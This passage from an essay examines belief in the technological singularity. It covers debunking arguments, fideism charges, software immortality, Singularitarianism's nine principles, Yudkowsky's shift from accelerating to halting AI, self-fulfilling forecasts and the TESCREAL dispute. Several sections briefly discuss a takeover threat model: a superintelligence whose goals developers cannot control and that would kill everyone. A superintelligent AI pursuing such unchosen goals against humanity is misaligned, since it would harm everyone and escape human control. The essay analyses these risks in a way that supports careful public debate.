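Kurzweil is describing how he reached his belief, while the comparison to religion is often about what the belief offers. Kevin Kelly, who does not share the belief, says in the same 2011 article that it attracts scientific, non-religious people and gives them "the same comforting idea that heaven offers". Both men could be right, since a forecast can be both well supported and comforting.

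Basing a forecast on data also helps only if the forecaster accepts it when the data contradict the forecast. When Newsweek listed many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as false, he replied that some were true and that others were "only a few years away", according to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*. Those others were still wrong about 2009, even if only by a few years.

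Yudkowsky complains that critics call the singularity a religion instead of addressing its theses. In his 2007 essay on the three schools of singularity thought, he mocked people who read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, miss all three theses, and conclude that some nerds have a "geek religion". Unlike a geek religion, the theses include claims that people can check, such as that change is accelerating or that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier.

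Horgan later asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether a self-improving AI would take off or stall depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapist either way. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, and said the way to find out is to look, not to observe that only foolish people believe in goblins.

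Yudkowsky thought people could find indirect evidence about future machines that nobody can observe yet. For example, if human intelligence were close to a ceiling, extra work on chess programs should have stopped improving them once they passed the best human players, but they kept improving.

Motives are also easy to invent. Horgan's article attributes belief in the singularity to yearning, but in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, he wonders whether Kurzweil still believes in it or is just selling books, lectures and health supplements. Either motive could explain what Kurzweil says, whether or not superintelligence is coming.

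### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists tested the ring structure against the behaviour of compounds, so its origin no longer matters.

Sigmund Freud, who traced religion to a wish for protection, avoided this mistake. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he called a belief an illusion if a wish plays a large part in it, and added that an illusion need not be false. He gave the example of a girl of modest family who dreams that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

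The origin of a belief matters when people would hold it whether or not it was true, so Yudkowsky went too far when he said that psychoanalysing people "never works" as a way to forecast facts. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but you would have no good reason to think so until you looked it up. Arguments like this, called debunking arguments, remove a reason for a belief without giving a reason for its opposite.

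Suppose that 60 of 100 technology enthusiasts would believe in the singularity if it were coming, and 55 would believe in it if it were not. An enthusiast's belief is then 60/55, or about 1.09, times as likely if the singularity is coming as if it is not. When someone who gives it a 20% chance meets one of the believers, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.09:4, and the probability rises to about 21%. The table shows how the result depends on what the enthusiasts are like.

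| The enthusiasts | Believe if it is true | Believe if it is false | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence well | 60 | 10 | 60% |
| Mostly follow their hopes | 60 | 55 | 21% |
| Follow only their hopes | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| Get it backwards | 55 | 60 | 19% |

A debunking argument can therefore greatly lower the confidence of someone who had trusted the enthusiasts. If they started at 20% and thought that only 10 in 100 enthusiasts would believe a false claim, meeting a believer raised their confidence to 60%. Learning that the real figure is 55 in 100 should lower it to 21%. It should not fall below 20%, because that would require enthusiasts to be more likely to believe the claim when it is false than when it is true, and wishful thinking gives no reason to expect this.

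The other evidence still counts just as much. If METR made a measurement that was five times as likely if the singularity were coming as if it weren't, it would raise a probability of 20% to 56%, or to 58% for someone who had also met the believer. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about religion. Some Mormons take a burning sensation in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true, but people who expect such a feeling may well have it even if the book is false, so the feeling is very weak evidence for the book and not evidence against it.

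Few people can judge the research on AI progress themselves, so most have to rely on someone else's opinion. If that opinion comes from an AI company's staff, they have good reason to ask whether the staff would be enthusiastic about the company's prospects regardless of the evidence. People who can check the measurements have much less need to ask this.

### Is the belief a matter of faith?

A critic can avoid the genetic fallacy by ignoring believers' motives and asking whether they have enough evidence. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) do this in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. Fideism is the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fideism*).

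Bringsjord and his co-authors compare the singularity to the Resurrection because both events are momentous, unseen and remote in time. They do not say that the singularity is supernatural, or that it will not happen. They recognise three bases for believing in such an event. A rationalist has a valid argument with premises that are all at least probable. An empiricist relies on direct perception. A fideist believes even though every available argument has at least one premise that is no more likely than not.

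Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so belief in the singularity has to rest on an argument, and the main one is Chalmers's. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" accepts that the argument is valid but disputes its first premise, that people will build human-level AI, even when the deadline is a century away.

They say the premise is not certain, because human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that complete infinitely many steps, and it is logically possible that the brain has similar powers. The premise was also not visibly coming true in 2012. A sharp toddler could converse far better than any computer, and no computer could write a program from the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function, even one simple enough for a beginners' class. They also doubt that the premise is probable, since work on AI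 in a sense began with Aristotle, but concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

Their last objection is that believers cannot say what would make the new machines more intelligent than people. The three authors do not count speed alone as greater intelligence. Programmers already know how to write a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game, so aliens with hardware fast enough to run it would not greatly impress us. The three wanted to know which functions the new machines could compute that humans cannot, and found no answer anywhere.

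The examples from 2012 are now out of date. Judges have mistaken a computer's conversation for a person's, and AI writes much of the code at the leading AI companies. In a reply printed with the paper, Vinge had already said the programming task sounded doable with the computers of the day. The first premise now looks at least probable, although the best models are still worse at office work than Epoch AI's staff.

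It is still logically possible that brains outdo ordinary computers, but without evidence this is hardly a reasonable doubt. Michael Anissimov also replied, citing the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple kind of computer called a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. The thesis does not settle whether brains do anything besides run algorithms. The recent mathematical proofs are better evidence against a special human power, because the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computation could not provide mathematical insight.

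The demand for new computable functions is too strict, because no ordinary computer could meet it. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out by hand any program that such a computer runs. By the same standard, Einstein was no more intelligent than the clerk, unless his brain had the extra powers that the three authors suspect.

The charge of fideism still applies to anyone who is sure of an intelligence explosion because of Chalmers's argument, though not to someone who gives it a 40% chance. His third premise requires a feedback loop that keeps going, and estimates of the returns to AI research lie on both sides of the point at which the loop would speed up. To be sure is therefore to treat a roughly even bet as settled. Probable premises also don't guarantee a probable conclusion. If each of the three has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all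 three are true is only 34%.

Vinge was not troubled by the comparison to religion. He thought that pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He even welcomed some reliance on faith over reason among entrepreneurs, since without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. This justifies commitment but doesn't make a forecast more credible. An entrepreneur may sensibly bet everything on a 10% chance, but calling it 90% would still be a bad forecast.

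### Would the copy be you?

In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises a different forecast, made by Kurzweil and Moravec among others, that people will live for ever as software. Even if Kurzweil is right about computers and brain scanners, this forecast also depends on a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information that could move from a brain to a computer, just as the same tune can be played on a piano or a violin. Proudfoot objects that someone could run two copies of your pattern after your death. If both copies are you, they are the same person, even if they are in different places. If neither is you, a single copy would not have been you either, since adding a second copy cannot change who the first one is.

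The theory also fits badly with the upgrades that people who exist as software are supposed to get. If you are a pattern and the pattern changes, you no longer exist. Defenders can reply that the new pattern only has to be close enough to the old one, but a thousand small upgrades could each meet that condition and together produce a pattern nothing like the original. Proudfoot considers letting survival be partly true, so that after many upgrades it might be 0.7 true that you are still alive, but points out that someone would have to explain what this means.

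Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he was alive would not be him, but adds, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot calls this faith in Voltaire's sense, which is believing what seems false to one's own understanding.

AI progress since 2012 has not affected this argument, because even an AI that proved every open conjecture would not show whether a copy of a dead mathematician would be that mathematician. The charge of faith is a little harsh, though. Proudfoot notes that a similar puzzle arises for theories that tie survival to the body, and philosophers often keep a theory with an unsolved problem because its rivals have problems too. In reply to her, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen called the puzzles "analytic nitpicking" because personal identity is vague in ordinary life. He thought people might survive having their body parts gradually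 replaced by electronics, but agreed that a copy made decades after death would lack the necessary continuity.

Her argument counts against Kurzweil's promise of immortality but does not affect Good's forecast, because an ultraintelligent machine could exist even if no human ever outlived their body.

### Do reminders of death increase belief in progress?

Proudfoot suggests that the singularity can serve as a therapy for fear of death, but notes that this would not make it false. She draws on terror management theory, which holds that people need certain beliefs to keep from being terrified by the knowledge that they will die. Psychologists test the theory by having some people write about their own death and others about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain, and then comparing their attitudes.

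Two sets of experiments come close to this question. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues (2009) found that people who had thought about death disagreed more strongly with an essay calling human progress an illusion. Miguel Farias and colleagues (2013) found that 52 rowers who were about to race expressed more faith in science than 48 who were only training. They then asked 60 other people to write about either death or dental pain, and those who wrote about death expressed more faith in science. Neither team asked about the singularity, and the rowers were nervous about a race rather than about dying.

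The wider theory has not replicated well. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found that death reminders had a moderate average effect, but journals are more likely to publish positive results, which can inflate such an average. The Many Labs 4 project (2022) repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. In the original, Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The project found no such effect, even in laboratories that had the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory objected that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. The failure does not directly refute the studies of progress and science, but a result from 60 people needs a large replication before it can count as strong evidence.

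### Can disbelief be wishful too?

People can also have reasons to want the forecast to be wrong. The singularity might take their jobs, make their skills worthless or kill them, and scoffing at it is an easy way to look sensible. The blogger who reposted part of Horgan's *IEEE Spectrum* article called the singularity "a whole mess of wishful thinking". He added that uploading would be silly and undesirable, and that he liked his body and knowing that he would one day die. His preferences are no better than Kurzweil's as evidence of whether the singularity will happen.

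Anissimov thinks many sceptics start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. That may be true of some, but offering it as a reason to believe in the singularity would be the genetic fallacy again. Sceptics who would dismiss the singularity whether or not it was coming provide almost no evidence about it, and neither do the hopeful enthusiasts.

Some skepticism about AI has proved wrong. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) said that there was no evidence for the singularity and that believing even in "mildly human-like AI" required considerable delusion. The second claim was wrong, since AI systems can now hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems. The article may still be right about the singularity, and its mistake need not have come from wishful thinking, because many careful forecasters also underestimated AI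 progress.

A better sign of wishful disbelief is changing the standard for machine intelligence after machines meet it. Vinge complained that people call AI's milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. Bringsjord and his co-authors at least said in advance that a computer coordinating every vehicle on the planet would not count as ultraintelligent.

AI Impacts has proposed testing for wishful thinking by comparing people's hopes with the dates they predict for superintelligence. Researchers could extend the test to sceptics by also asking people how much they personally stand to lose from it. If those with the most to lose gave the latest dates, even when they had seen the same evidence as everyone else, that would suggest that some of the disbelief is wishful.

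## What does it mean to call the belief a moral philosophy?

Someone who has judged the evidence on superintelligence still has to decide what to do about it. Some people who expected the singularity concluded that they ought to help bring it about. Wikipedia's *Portal:Philosophy/Selected article/38*, a short 2007 article, calls their outlook Singularitarianism and defines it as "a moral philosophy" based on the belief that a singularity is possible. A moral philosophy normally explains what makes actions right or wrong. Singularitarianism clearly has a goal, but it is doubtful that it has such an explanation.

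### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", according to the transhumanist glossary *Lexicon of Terms*. Ten years later, More (2001), the Extropians' president, still listed it among the obvious words missing from the group's glossary.

By then Yudkowsky had taken over the word. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, he says he decided to build a Singularitarian movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In his *Singularitarian Principles*, published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001, he wrote that the ending would now mean "advocate of" rather than "believer in", and that "Singularity" would refer to the event rather than the idea. Someone who merely thought the event probable was no longer a Singularitarian, as Worley states explicitly in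 *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for newcomers.

Kurzweil added a third meaning in *The Singularity Is Near*, defining a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. This requires more than Plus's belief but less than Yudkowsky's activism, so a reader who reflected and decided to stop saving for retirement would qualify. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* reports that others have since used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

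The encyclopedia's definition kept the activism and added a condition. In the 2007 text, Singularitarians think the singularity is desirable "if and only if guided safely". Wikipedia (2011) instead has "desirable if guided prudently", which leaves open the possibility that an unguided singularity could also be desirable.

The phrase "moral philosophy" does not appear in the main text of the *Principles*. Yudkowsky says one definitional rule "has nothing to do with morality or motives", and he accepts members who help out of mere curiosity. The label seems to come from people who described the movement later.

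### The nine principles

Yudkowsky treats four of his nine principles as part of the definition of a Singularitarian: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. The other five describe what most Singularitarians think, and someone can reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian.

The principle called Singularity allows more than one account of the event. Yudkowsky's definition refers to greater-than-human intelligence, but in his preface he also admits people who mean "a drastic global change brought about by accelerated technological progress". Someone who expected only a vast economic boom could therefore join. Under another principle, Ultratechnology, the event must have natural, technological causes.

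Activism comes in degrees. Helping when a chance arises scores 25%, looking for chances scores 50%, and full-scale planning scores 80%. Yudkowsky conceded that for many members, activism might mean waiting for something to do, as long as they had the will to do it.

Globalism excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Someone who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind is trying to bring about a singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky compares the rule to libertarianism, which means wanting liberty for a whole society, for whatever reason. Globalism does not require kindness, and a Singularitarian may even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, provided that she expects to die too.

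Apotheosis, the first of the descriptive principles, is the hope of endless life and growth for everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop these deaths. Yet he did not put human survival above everything else. He thought that if superintelligences broke people up for spare atoms, they might conceivably be right, and he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good".

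Yudkowsky makes his main practical argument under Solidarity. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible", because someone would sooner or later build either a superintelligence or a superweapon. He most feared a war fought with nanotechnology, and thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would let people now alive die of old age, and that the force needed to impose it would drive the research into secret projects, probably under rogue states or terrorists.

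The next principle is intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that almost everyone in the past, including his younger self, would have got the deepest moral questions wrong, so people today are probably still getting them wrong. He concluded that better minds offer the best hope of getting them right, and called intelligence "the essence of morality". He also hoped that respect for intelligence would stop supporters from becoming stupid fanatics.

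Independence means that each Singularitarian treats the singularity as a personal goal and would keep working toward it alone if all the others died. A donor who funds another member's project is pursuing her own goal, so that member owes her neither gratitude nor obedience.

Nonsuppression is the principle that members should not block technologies they dislike. Yudkowsky compared suppressing technologies to trying to steer a car by shooting out its tyres. He applied the principle even to nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a very short global war. He argued that rival groups of futurists would otherwise waste their effort on sabotage, that a ban in the democracies would leave development to worse people, and that public fear of one technology would spread to AI. He also doubted that he knew which technologies humanity could do without.

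### From "possible" to "ought"

Even if people can build a superintelligence, it doesn't follow that they should, any more than it does for nerve gas. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morals tend to move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The *Principles* never lists its premises, but its argument needs something like these eight.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
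|---|---|---|
| People can create a superintelligence | Fact | A long run of well-funded failures |
| Without one, a superweapon may soon destroy humanity | Fact | Decades in which no such weapon appears |
| A superintelligence would probably help people rather than kill them | Fact | Evidence that builders cannot control an AI's goals |
| Work done now improves the outcome | Fact | Evidence that the outcome is the same whatever people do |
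| Long life, growth and an end to suffering are good | Value | Moral argument only |
| Everyone's life counts | Value | Moral argument only |
| It is right to risk everyone's life for a large enough gain | Value | Moral argument only |
| People ought to work for great goods within their reach | Value | Moral argument only |

Evidence has weakened the second premise. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought that was probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. No nanotechnological war had happened by 2026. The danger may still come, but the urgency in 2000 depended on a deadline that has passed.

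No observation could refute the value premises in the same way. The seventh premise, about risk, is an example. In a comment below *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009), one reader wrote that if a button would bring about a singularity that was 75% likely to kill everyone, they would already have pressed it, because life is so bad for so many people. Someone who finds this monstrous may still agree with the commenter about what the button would do, the odds, and the amount of misery in the world. Moral argument can still make progress, for example by asking whether the people in misery would want the button pressed and whether anyone may decide for them.

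The sixth premise is stronger than Globalism, which even selfish members can satisfy. A member who only wanted to live for ever and thought that everyone would get the same chance would have a reason to work for the singularity, but not a duty. So the *Principles* contains at least two arguments with the same practical conclusion, one from self-interest and one from concern for others.

Singularitarianism is thin as a moral philosophy. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, gives guidance on lying, debts, animals and taxes. Singularitarianism gives almost none on these, and its members get their views on them from elsewhere. The campaign against smallpox was similar, since Christians, utilitarians and people who simply feared the disease could all support it. In the FAQ, Worley answers "Yes and no" to whether Singularitarians share a philosophy,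 and says that they grew out of transhumanism more on technological than on philosophical grounds. In the parent movement, by contrast, More (1998) presents Extropianism as a philosophy in *The Extropian Principles* and begins from values such as reason, progress and human well-being.

Only the principle of Intelligence comes close to a theory of ethics. If people are too limited to know what is right, and a superintelligence could find out, then creating one might be a duty whatever else is true about morality. That argument would not need values from any other ethical theory. Yudkowsky developed it before he wrote the *Principles* and later considered it his worst mistake.

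### Yudkowsky's reversal

He reconstructed the argument from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences. In 1997 he had begun by supposing that life might have no meaning. If it has none, every action is worth zero, so this possibility doesn't affect the expected value of any choice. The ranking of choices is the same whether its probability is 10% or 90%, and people can act as if life has a meaning. Since humans had failed to agree on what the meaning was, a superintelligence would have to find it. By his argument, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

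The argument works only if a machine clever enough to discover what is right would also do it. A superintelligence might understand human morality perfectly and be no more moved by it than a historian is by Aztec religion. Yudkowsky says he had imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked it out, and had assumed that people mean this force when they call something right. He had also noticed the objection that an "ought" can follow only from another "ought". He replied at the time that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since real things come only from other real things, and he left the puzzle for the superintelligence to solve.

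Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. The 2001 text of the *Principles* still says that superintelligent "probably" means super-ethical, but adds that it is unknown whether this would amount to kindness. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from the same year, treats whether such a mind would benefit the world as a separate question from how to create it, and proposes designs meant to make it benevolent. The essay on his 1997 argument goes further and says that nobody should build a superintelligence based on a best guess.

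In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had wanted Singularitarians to fight or evade AI regulation, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead calls for governments to agree on a worldwide halt. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot reliably choose what the systems will want, and a superintelligence that wanted something else would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live.

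His values changed less than his advice did. In 2000 he wanted to save everyone alive, and he still does. He also still thinks superintelligence is possible and will transform the world if people keep developing AI. He mainly reversed the third premise, about what the machine would do, although he also dropped the idea that he could welcome human extinction for the sake of a higher good.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that premise. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay whom a friendly superintelligence could have saved, if it would have ended death. That is 0.9% of the roughly 6.1 billion people alive in 2000. Counting only those people, a year's delay would have been justified if it raised humanity's chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought delay would lower that chance, because nanotechnology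 might come first, so he had two reasons to oppose it. In 2025, he thinks that going ahead means almost certain death, so the same concern for human life leads him to accept a delay of decades.

### Likelihood and desirability

Whether someone expects the singularity is a separate question from whether they think it would be good. Treder, a transhumanist, thought an "intelligence-driven discontinuity" likely before the end of the century but objected to calling it desirable, because even its supporters admitted that its effects were so uncertain. Commenters protested that he was attacking views Yudkowsky had held as a teenager, and that nobody around the Singularity Institute assumed a good outcome. Another commenter answered that Kurzweil had created far more fans of the singularity than the institute had, and that most of them had not absorbed the warning that a good outcome was not assured.

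Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, also takes the singularity seriously without advocating it. He considers it neither good nor evil in itself, since it could turn out wonderfully or horribly, and he thinks advocating something with that range of outcomes would be immoral. Instead, he advocates a particular result, that humans become compassionate and creative superintelligences. He also rejects indifference to whether humans have a place in the future, and so disagrees with the willingness to die for something better expressed in the 2000 text.

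The table sorts several positions by how likely their holders think superintelligence is and how good they think it would be. The last column is there because people who agree on both can still recommend different things.

| Who | Likely? | Good? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes, with the singularity in 2045 | Mostly | Stay healthy enough to see it |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Yes, if humanity survives | Probably | Build it as fast as possible |
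| Effective accelerationists | Yes | Yes | Speed up and resist regulation |
| Amodei, 2026 | Yes, perhaps soon | Depends on how people build it | Slow the riskiest steps |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes, unless governments stop it | No, with present methods | Halt development worldwide |
| Horgan, 2008 | No | Attractive, if it were real | Work on present problems such as poverty |

Effective accelerationism is a loose movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Some of its founders argue from physics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should go along with this. Hume's objection applies directly, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along, just as cancer cells' ability to capture energy very well is not a reason to help them grow.

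Others have a better argument, which Yudkowsky would have recognised in 2000. According to Brennan's summary in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the investor Marc Andreessen, who sympathises with the movement, thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for the deaths of those it could have saved. Solidarity makes the same case against delay, but its version involves nanotechnology. The argument works only if the risk of disaster is very small, because the deaths that AI might prevent have to outweigh the deaths that it might cause.

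People who want to pace AI accept both halves of that comparison. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. By the same rough arithmetic as before, with today's population and death rate, a single 90-day wait is justified if it raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points. A critic of the plan therefore has to argue that the risk is tiny, that waiting would not reduce it, or that slowing down would create other dangers, such as letting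 a less careful country take the lead.

Someone can also be committed to shaping the singularity without wanting to hasten it. The later *Singularity Principles*, introduced in Transpolitica's *The principles in depth*, are recommendations for making disruptive technology turn out well. They cover how to examine goals and possible outcomes, which features to want in a technology, and how to develop it responsibly. Yudkowsky's 2000 definition would exclude someone who followed all of them but preferred that the singularity never happen.

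### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect the weather. The sociologist Robert Merton described the simplest case in 1948 and called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

*The Plan to Singularity* openly uses the effect. Yudkowsky called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it. His dates of 2005 and 2010 were targets, which he said were not the most likely dates. He listed what the easiest path would need, including rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in self-improving AI, and no interference from politicians. He wanted to spread the idea among people who could act on it.

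Some of this happened, though not as Yudkowsky planned. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped start. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and other people would probably have built such companies eventually. Still, Yudkowsky spent twenty years warning about superintelligence and seems to have helped attract the money and talent now going into it.

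Self-fulfilling forecasts also complicate the claim that nobody can stop the singularity. Suppose two companies would prefer to go slowly, but each will race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 30%. Both will race if a forecaster they trust announces an 80% chance of a race, and neither will if the forecaster announces 5%. Either forecast looks accurate afterwards, but that does not show that the other outcome was impossible. Vinge's argument that no country can risk holding back is self-fulfilling in the same way, as is the belief in inevitability that Worley attributes to Singularitarians, because both become truer as more people accept them.

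Moore's law is a milder case. From the 1990s, chip makers used the expected rate of doubling to plan their research, and each company knew that its rivals and suppliers were working to the same schedule. The curve that Kurzweil extrapolated was therefore partly a result of the industry's efforts to keep to it.

Belief cannot make a perpetual motion machine run, however much money investors put into it. Similarly, if the returns to AI research are too low for a feedback loop to speed up, enthusiasm will make progress slow down sooner but will not produce an intelligence explosion. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, as warnings about population growth may have done by encouraging governments to support birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably hope that theirs will, since they predict a disaster in order to persuade people to prevent it. Cannon argues against fatalism on practical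 grounds, because nobody knows for certain that human choices make no difference, and people who assume they make none will not try to choose well.

### The TESCREAL dispute

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most prominent moral attack on Singularitarianism in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped it with six other outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (much like Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalists in this sense belong to the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that effects on the distant future matter enormously.

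Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes persist among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to work instead on well-defined tasks for which people can write safety rules.

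Transhumanism has at least one real historical link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. But descent alone proves little about people who came later. What Singularitarians themselves said and did is more useful evidence, and it is mixed. Yudkowsky's Globalism holds that a superintelligence would treat all humans alike, whatever their talents or opinions, which is the opposite of selecting the fit. Worley's FAQ, however, mentions a "vulgar" public and expresses a hope of recruiting someone who might otherwise "die a starving artist in some gutter". *The Plan to Singularity* discusses whether it would be ethical to leave "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but treats the question as academic because the idea will spread anyway. These passages show contempt for ordinary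 people and a wish to avoid their scrutiny, but not a plan to control who has children.

Brennan grants that the acronym is useful for outsiders, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies but share several assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share these assumptions as if they shared a creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The table above supports Brennan, since Yudkowsky appears in two rows.

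Torres has also called the bundle a new secular religion that promises a heaven people build for themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature, and Brennan points out that premature babies depend on machines to breathe. In Brennan's view, Torres and the people Torres criticises disagree about which utopia to aim for, but both would accept sacrifices to get there.

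Brennan is less convincing in claiming that philosophy hardly enters into the choice between working on AI and working on climate change because the real disagreement is over how dangerous AI is. That holds if the danger is large, but if it is small, the choice depends heavily on whom one counts. In the calculation for 2000, a year's delay had to raise the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points to justify the harm to people then alive. If one also counts, for each of those people, a hundred more who will live only if humanity survives, the figure falls to about 0.009 percentage points. A longtermist would then accept great harm to people alive today for a reduction in risk that nobody could measure, the kind of trade that worries Torres. Brennan answers that in practice longtermists refuse to follow such arguments to their conclusions, but admits that they find it hard to say where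 they stop or why.

Brennan's essay deals mostly with Torres's other writing and says little about the 2024 paper's discussion of eugenics or harm from existing systems. That part of the critique does not depend on any forecast. If the attempt to build AGI exploits badly paid workers or concentrates power in a few companies, it does so whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives. Gebru and Torres therefore do not fit clearly into any row of the table. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody should be trying to build such a machine, but they would say so even if the attempt were certain to fail.
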